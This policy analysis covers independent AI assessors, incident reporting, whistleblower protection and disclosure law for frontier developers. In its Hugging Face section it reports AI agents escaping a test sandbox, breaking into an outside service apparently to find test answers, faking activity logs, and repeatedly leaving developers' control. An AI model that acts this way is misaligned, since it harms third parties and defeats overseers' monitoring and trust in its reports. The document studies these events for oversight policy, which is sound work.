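The July text has a separate, weaker check for developers too small to need an IVO. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year to report whether it had followed its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. An auditor could still expect to lose next year's contract if its report was harsh. And because the audit measures compliance with the developer's own rules, a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

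Illinois also requires annual independent audits, but the developer hires the auditor. Auditors could have had little to check in the first year, because the state's duty to have a safety framework starts no earlier than the audits do. But California's SB 53 already requires the same large companies to have frameworks.

Two California bills from 2025 tried to shape the market for assessors without making audits compulsory for frontier developers. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Developers that chose to be certified would have gained a defense against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient certifier. If the certifier was lax, injured people could lose their best chance of compensation. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem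 by protecting the assessor from lawsuits instead of the developer.

AB 1405, a more modest bill, would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state, which would have published a list of them and let people report misconduct. A public register could expose a dishonest auditor after the fact, but developers would still have chosen whom to hire.

### METR at Anthropic

While legislators debate mandatory disclosure, developers have started giving outside assessors access on terms the developers negotiate themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving employee-like access to staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally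 privileged information or model architectures.

*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly question these without revealing what they cover. METR had to bargain for such terms. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

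Other assessors at Anthropic have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

METR does not accept payment from developers, but they give it access to their models and free use of them for research, engineering and evaluations. So far this does not seem to have deterred it from criticizing them. In November, the month Anthropic planned to list its shares, METR reported that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an AP story published by Boston 25 News, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report with a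 private version and other internal data, and found that the public one understated the acceleration.

This project was separate from the embedded team's work, and it is only one case. Still, METR corrected a developer's public account at an awkward moment for the developer, as an outside assessor should. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a serious reason to withhold them from the public, but a weaker one to withhold them from a regulator that can keep secrets.

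Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so it would survive losing Anthropic as a client. But it also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic acknowledged the problem when it announced the deal and said pooled or government funding would be better.

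Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic compares the METR team to bank examiners. The comparison fits how the team works, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. No US law requires Anthropic to keep METR, or to replace it if the arrangement ends.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Chief executive Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access." On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

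Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest project whose terms are public. Six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. They will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen during internal use, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal them. OpenAI may withhold information on security, technical or intellectual property grounds, but has agreed not to do so just because it is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

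Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that such conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots." She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

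Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company skipped a test before giving a model to staff. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and how the refusal limited its conclusions. Readers would not know how serious the missing fact was.

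Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior in its models. It takes no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but not to the public. No law requires the committee to tell a regulator about them.

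METR will examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which is less than it proposed. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, that work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This makes Goodfire look more like a contractor than an auditor.

| Arrangement | Team and period | What the developer can keep out of the public report | What the assessor can tell the public about this |
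| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Narrowly defined confidential details | Can dispute a redaction without revealing its content |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Confidential evidence; employees' statements that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't otherwise establish | Can report refusals and how they limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | Can report refused requests and their effect |
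| IVO under the July FRONTIER Act | Ongoing, with regular reports | Trade secrets, security details and similar material, with reasons | Must describe limits on its access; government gets the full report |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the projects but points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit would check this. OpenAI says that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Starting small is reasonable for a company letting outsiders near its most valuable secrets, but the effort would be easier to trust if OpenAI set a date for granting the access Altman promised.

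### Private firms or government staff

Private assessors can offer salaries closer to those at AI companies than governments can, hire quickly and change their tests without waiting for a new regulation. They can also specialize, as Apollo does in deceptive behavior and SecureBio in biology. Government staff do not depend on developers for business. They can hold the security clearances needed for realistic weapons tests, and the law can give them access that a developer may not negotiate down. But they may face political pressure, and a low salary can make a later job at a developer attractive.

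There may also be too few private assessors to meet demand. METR is already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and its early 2026 pilot study also covered Google and Meta, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. If a law required them all to use licensed assessors, and only two or three qualified, releases could be delayed until an assessor was available.

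This has happened with medical devices in Europe, where manufacturers pay private "notified bodies" to certify their products. Stricter EU rules took effect in 2021, when few of these bodies were approved to certify devices under them. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates. In 2023, the EU pushed back the deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, partly to avoid shortages in hospitals.

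The FRONTIER Act guards against a similar backlog by starting the IVO requirement a year after the under secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. If no organization qualified for a license, the requirement would never start. A strict test of independence, like the EU's rule for outside experts, makes it more likely that none would qualify.

A shortage of assessors would help independence in one way, because a developer with only two to choose from could not easily shop around. But it would make the threat of revoking an assessor's license less believable. Financial auditing has had this problem since 2002, when the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, left four giant firms. When federal prosecutors investigated one of the four, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled instead of indicting it, amid concern that a conviction would leave only three.

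With only about five frontier developers, the government could combine the two approaches. It could assign private assessors, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and have its own staff repeat a sample of their tests and run the classified tests. Such a fund would be affordable. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $2 billion between them over five years, or $400 million a year. If each assessor cost $500,000 a year, including computing, a fund of that size would support 800 assessors.

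## Incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reports can tell a regulator about events that happen after an outside assessor has left a company. They also describe what a model did, whereas a scheduled assessment gives the developer's view of what it might do. If a model escapes from a test environment that its developer had assessed as secure, the regulator learns from the report that the assessment was wrong and can tell other developers to look for the same weakness.

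How much the regulator learns depends on what the law counts as an incident, when the reporting period starts and how long it lasts, who receives the report, and what the developer must send afterward.

### What developers must report, and how fast

| Law or proposal | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Loss of control or access to weights that kills or injures; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour report |
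| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | 72 hours | State office that administers the law |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; other serious harm | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | European AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Any loss of control or unauthorized access to weights; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under secretary of commerce; law enforcement for the 24-hour report |

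The American definitions treat harm as catastrophic only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Most incidents a regulator would want to hear about fall far below that threshold. The main improvement in the FRONTIER Act, according to the July text on Rep. Trahan's website, is that a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. However, the bill does not define "loss of control," so a developer could argue that a model that briefly reached a forbidden website was under control the whole time.

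The EU Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, even when they injure nobody. It covers near misses less clearly, because the four deadlines apply to harm or a breach that has already happened.

The 24-hour rules send the most urgent reports to people who may not know what to do with them. A police department, for example, probably can't respond to a warning that a model has copied itself onto someone else's servers. The FRONTIER Act leaves unclear whether the under secretary would get a copy of such a report, though legislators could fix this by adding a sentence.

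Only the EU Code sets a timetable for follow-up reports. As Kodama and Chen explain, developers must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the incident's root cause and what the developer has done about it. The FRONTIER Act would let developers amend a report "as necessary," which leaves the timing largely to them.

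### When a company knows something

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. It can be unclear when discovery happens, because the team that sees something alarming may not be the team that would understand it. The rule also gives developers a reason to monitor less closely, because a company with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents.

The FRONTIER Act would start the reporting period earlier, once a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer could not wait for its investigation to finish before reporting. But the period would not start if the developer missed facts that a careful company would have noticed.

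American health privacy rules treat a hospital as having discovered a data breach on the first day it knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence. They also count the hospital as knowing if any employee other than the person who committed the breach knows. An AI law could copy this wording. Regulators and developers would argue about what counts as reasonable diligence, but a developer that had switched off its monitoring could no longer use its ignorance as an excuse.

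### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the models with reduced safeguards in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. AI agents built on the models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

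In late May, an internal team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident after agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not understand the significance of those messages. The company fixed some weaknesses and restarted its hacking tests.

OpenAI's public announcement came before every deadline in the table, if the deadlines are counted from July 20. A 72-hour report would have been due on July 23, the EU's five-day report on July 25 and a California report on August 4. Shorter deadlines would have made no difference here, but counting from an earlier date might have. If the unauthorized internet access in May counted as a loss of control, a 72-hour report would have been due about six weeks before the breach. Counting from July 5, the report would have been due on July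 8, the day before the first action that Hugging Face later reconstructed. No regulator could have done much with one day's notice, but whoever at OpenAI had to write the report might have found the team that had seen agents online in May.

California did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53, Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

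That last point is debatable. The exclusion applies to evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. According to Mission Local, outside investigators found that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. Under SB 53, deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring can count as an incident even if no one is injured, as long as it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state could have argued that the agents' deception met this test. Its officials did not, which suggests the definition needs to be clearer as well as broader.

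Whether the EU's five-day deadline applied depended partly on which model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) first blamed a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release" model. A week later, it said the second model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and in August it called the prototype the main cause. A developer could dispute whether the AI Act covers such a model. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents had also copied private data from Hugging Face, so the deadline probably applied if that model was on sale in Europe, although the European Commission could not yet enforce the rules. OpenAI's changing account shows why a regulator needs follow-up reports as well as a fast first one.

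OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But Mission Local reports that they could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it responded. They could therefore say a good deal about the agents, but not whether OpenAI should have acted on what its staff saw in May.

### What California alleges

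California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on November 16. He alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. By then, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Not all of these incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

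Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that its tests were under strict control. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists two claims, public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim depends on the breach being reportable under SB 53. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

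Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions," according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Detrow and Myrow, 2026). It says it has briefed the office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. It also says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems.

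Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other its evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. However, a settlement might end the case first. A lawsuit would also take longer to reveal a number that incident reports would have supplied as the events occurred.

The figure of 80 weakens the usual argument against a broader definition, which is that trivial reports would overwhelm regulators. Even if each of the five best-known developers had as many incidents, regulators would receive 400 reports, which a small team could read. Most would probably be dull, and the useful ones might be those that resembled something another company had reported a month earlier.

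Governor Newsom's plan to cover any loss of control would achieve much of this. It would also cut most deadlines from 15 days to two, as Wiblin notes. OpenAI itself has called for SB 53 to go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

### Aviation's bargain with pilots

Developers will be more willing to report near misses if they do not expect each report to be used as evidence against them. Aviation regulators had the same problem with pilots, who feared that their reports would be used against them.

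On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

The FAA started a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, as long as it involved no crime or accident and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

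NASA can keep a pilot's incident report anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Anonymity would be harder to provide with about five frontier developers. If a report described an unreleased model breaking out of a very large training run, rivals could probably guess whose model it was, and they might also learn how capable it was.

NASA's program protects individuals, too, and extending leniency to companies is riskier. Under a separate FAA program, airlines can avoid penalties by disclosing violations and fixing them. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for cracks. It then flew them on 1,451 more flights over about a week, with an FAA supervisor's agreement. Two FAA inspectors objected and eventually took the matter to Congress.

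A narrower bargain could still work for AI. The law could bar regulators from using a prompt report of a near miss as evidence for a fine, while still letting them punish a developer that carried on without fixing the problem. Separating the office that receives reports from the one that sues, as California already does, would help. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and then sue over violations, which might make developers' lawyers more guarded about what they write.

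But leniency does nothing about a company that prefers to keep quiet. For that, a regulator needs someone inside to speak up.

### How Japan exposed its informant

In 1989, Kei Sugaoka, an inspector working for General Electric, found cracks in a steam dryer at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. He later said that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had wanted the cracks removed from the inspection video. General Electric laid him off in 1998, and in 2000 he wrote to the Japanese ministry that regulated nuclear safety.

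Officials asked TEPCO about the allegations and gave the company the whistleblower's name. TEPCO denied wrongdoing, and the inquiry dragged on for two years until General Electric began to cooperate. In August 2002, the regulator disclosed 29 suspected cases of falsified or concealed inspection records at three plants. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks.

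TEPCO had filed its inspection records on time, but more than a decade of scheduled reporting had not revealed the problem. The regulator learned of it from one man who had seen the cracks himself. He had already lost his job, which may have made him freer to write than colleagues who still had theirs. Those colleagues would have had good reason to stay silent after seeing the regulator give his name to the company. Japan passed a general whistleblower law in 2004 and replaced its nuclear regulator after the 2011 disaster.

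### Who can speak up about AI

SB 53 gives special protection to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues who can act on the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them. The limit on contracts matters because, until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with losing their vested shares if they criticized the company.

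Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. Other employees in California have to rely on an older state law, which protects them if they reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a law or regulation.

SB 53's narrow definition of an incident also weakens its whistleblower rules. Suppose an ordinary OpenAI engineer had called the attorney general in May about agents reaching the internet. Nobody was hurt, so OpenAI's failure to report it would probably not have broken SB 53. The engineer would have had to cite some other violation, such as a breach of the company's own safety framework or a misleading public statement. A safety researcher could have relied on the danger itself, but would have had to connect a few unusual web requests to a possible catastrophe.

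The special protection also covers only the developer's own employees. Someone who worked for a contractor, as Sugaoka did, would have to rely on the general law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's labor law protects former employees and some independent contractors as well as current staff.

European law gives whistleblowers stronger formal protection. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations. It protects contractors and former staff, requires authorities to keep a source's identity confidential, and makes an employer that punishes a whistleblower prove that it had another reason. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act. But Kodama and Chen note that these protections apply to people whose contracts fall under EU law, and the largest American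 developers employ many of their researchers in California. Developers that sign the EU Code promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports serious risks to the authorities, though a researcher in San Francisco might find that promise hard to enforce in court.

Bonta's suit also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). His office has asked anyone with information to come forward. Outsiders can sometimes find incidents too. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale group found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-used German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. But outsiders can find only what agents leave in public, and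 the May warnings were inside OpenAI.

The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, presumably including employees, report incidents confidentially. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer, but could ignore those from anyone else. Requiring a review of all reports would be safer.

Keeping a name secret may not be enough to protect a source at an AI company. If only six people saw an AI agent do something and a regulator asks the company about it, the company can infer that the source is one of those six. Regulators could make the source harder to identify by sending the same question to every frontier developer, as the US nuclear regulator did with reactor operators after Fukushima, though for a different reason. They might also learn that the same thing had happened at other companies.

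## Trade secrets, free speech and other legal limits

A developer that has to report an incident or admit an assessor may object that its safety information is a trade secret, which is valuable because rivals don't have it, or that the government has no right to make it speak. In the United States, both objections are much stronger against a duty to publish information than against a duty to send it to a regulator. A developer can tell officials in confidence how it monitors its models and still have a secret, but it loses the secret once it posts the same description on its website.

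### Who redacts, and who sees the full text

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that includes the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*. Developers may redact these documents to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

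The law does not require the developer to send the state the unredacted version, and it gives officials no procedure for contesting a redaction. The attorney general could presumably sue the developer for removing more than it needed to, but would have to do so without having read the missing text. The state does receive incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal risk, which are exempt from its public records law.

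Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act on Rep. Trahan's website, a developer that redacted a document before publishing it would have to send the under secretary of commerce an unredacted copy. The under secretary and the US attorney general could both see an IVO's full report. If either of them, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports, thought the public version hid too much, the under secretary would have 30 days to rule on the redaction. The bill does not explicitly require the developer to then publish what it wrongly removed, though that is presumably the intention. Journalists and outside researchers could not ask for a ruling.

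The bill protects developers by exempting IVO reports from public requests under the Freedom of Information Act, but the exemption doesn't cover incident reports or quarterly summaries, which come under a different section. Officials who wanted to withhold those would have to rely on the Act's general exemption for confidential business information.

In Europe, developers that sign the Code of Practice give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, except where national security law requires redactions. They publish summaries if needed to assess or reduce the risks. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and source code, to request only the data they strictly need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. EU citizens and residents can ask the Commission for documents it holds. It can withhold them to protect commercial interests, unless there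 is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and the applicant can challenge a refusal in court.

| Law or bill | Who redacts | Who reviews the redactions | Who sees the full text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, published documents | Developer | Nobody routinely | Developer |
| SB 53, incident reports and internal-risk summaries | No public version | Not applicable | Office of Emergency Services |
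| FRONTIER Act, July text | Developer | Under secretary, for IVO reports | Under secretary; US attorney general too, for IVO reports |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer for its own summaries; Commission for documents it releases | EU courts, if someone challenges a refusal | AI Office |

### What secrecy protects

Developers have good reasons to keep some safety information from the public. Charnock and colleagues, who favor more disclosure, point out that figures on how a developer divides its computing power could reveal a new training run well before release. Rivals that saw a large shift toward internal use might also feel they had to speed up their own internal use. Publishing the figures would then intensify the race that makes safety information important.

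Details of safeguards can also help people get around them. Suppose a report said that a filter for weapons questions examined only the last 20 messages of a conversation. An attacker would then know to spread the questions over 40 messages. A model could learn the same thing if its training data included the report, which is a problem for a developer worried that its models may try to evade monitoring.

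Hackers can also steal information from regulators. In January 2024, they broke into a system that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency used to collect security plans and vulnerability assessments from high-risk chemical plants. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had copied anything, but warned the companies that their information might have been accessed. A database of every frontier developer's safeguards would be at least as attractive a target. Officials could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive documents at the developer's office without taking copies.

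Charnock and colleagues propose publishing high-level summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outside assessors. They also suggest short delays before publication. For example, a regulator might learn immediately which earlier model an internal one came from, and the public would learn later. Delays work well for secrets that lose their value quickly. Sharing details with a few outsiders can also improve a developer's safeguards. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

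Companies tend to claim more secrets than they have when claiming has no downside. Since 2018, Oregon has required drug manufacturers to explain large price increases and report the costs and profits behind them. The state normally posts the information online, but companies can mark parts of it as trade secrets. By May 2020, they had made 4,865 claims in 1,112 reports, or more than four per report, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The state may override a claim if the public interest requires it, but at the time of the ruling it had never done so. An AI regulator could discourage excessive claims by requiring a specific reason and an end date for each redaction.

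### Monsanto's pesticide data

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, and some trade secrets count as property. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned safety data.

Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studies of its pesticides' effects on health and the environment to get permission to sell them. The company said the data had cost more than $23 million to develop. Monsanto sued after Congress allowed the agency in 1978 to publish much of this data and, with some limits, to use it when considering rivals' applications.

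The Supreme Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets, so the government could owe Monsanto compensation for disclosing data submitted in that period. After the law changed in 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency might publish its data but submitted it anyway in order to sell its products. It therefore had no reasonable expectation of secrecy for that data and no claim to compensation.

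Suppose Congress promised AI developers confidentiality in 2027 and then ordered the regulator to publish their assessments in 2029. A developer would have a good claim for the assessments it had submitted before the order and a much weaker one for those it submitted afterward. Legislators who might want material published later should therefore state that possibility in the original law.

Advance notice may not be enough if the secret is valuable and the company gets little in return for it. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if this might benefit public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled that publishing them would take the companies' property without compensation. A rival could use a cigarette recipe to copy the product, but a finding that a model escaped a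 test environment would be little help in building a similar model. A detailed account of how the developer trained the model would be closer to the recipe.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Oregon and other western states, rejected a similar claim against Oregon's drug law in 2025. The judge who dissented on free speech agreed with the result on property, because Oregon's trade secret law had long had a public-interest exception. The industry group PhRMA (2026) argues in its petition to the Supreme Court that the ruling means drug manufacturers can never claim compensation for published trade secrets. On June 22, the Court asked the federal government whether it should hear the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). If the Court hears it, the decision could change what an AI regulator may publish.

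### Food stamps and public records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but agencies can withhold confidential commercial information. For decades, courts generally considered information confidential if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court stopped requiring proof of substantial competitive harm before the government could withhold business information as confidential. A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each store received from the national food stamp program. Lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because it had not shown that they would cause the stores such harm. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, saying that information is confidential at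 least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

Most unpublished safety data from AI developers would easily meet this test if the regulator promised confidentiality. The developer would not have to show that a rival could use the data, so the exemption could cover a test result that was merely embarrassing. One precedent is *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), in which a federal appeals court let the commission withhold safety reports that an industry institute had given it voluntarily.

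Developers therefore have less reason to fear that a report to a federal regulator will end up in a newspaper. But journalists and researchers also can't count on public records requests to find out what the regulator knows. If legislators want the public to see incident counts, for example, they should write a publication requirement into the law.

### When a disclosure law compels speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the tests that courts use for laws requiring disclosure:

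- The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is lenient. The government can usually require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.
- The *Central Hudson* test also applies to commercial speech but is stricter. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
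- Strict scrutiny applies to most other compelled speech. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.

The outcome often depends on which test a court applies, and that choice has become harder to predict. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required licensed pregnancy clinics, even those that opposed abortion, to post notices about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court ruled that the lenient test for uncontroversial disclosures did not apply because abortion is a controversial topic. Companies have since used the decision to challenge laws unrelated to abortion.

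*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a closer parallel to AI disclosure rules. California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, misinformation and similar content. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked those requirements. Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* quotes the court's reasoning that a company's beliefs on such subjects do not become commercial speech just because it writes them into a policy.

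A court may block a reporting requirement on free speech grounds even if the reports would be confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, although only the attorney general would have received the assessments. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (Goldman, 2024) explains that confidentiality made no difference, partly because a business would have had to decide which content was harmful and so act as a censor for the state.

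### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The first major test for AI concerns California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary covers 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025, saying that the law compelled it to speak and destroyed its trade secrets.

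On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers choose between models. For instance, a doctor might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

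However, Bernal applied *Central Hudson* instead of the lenient test, and said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge did not declare the law constitutional. Bernal found only that xAI had not met the high standard for an early order blocking the law.

The company appealed. At a hearing on November 18, the Ninth Circuit judges seemed skeptical of its case and cited their court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The judges had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

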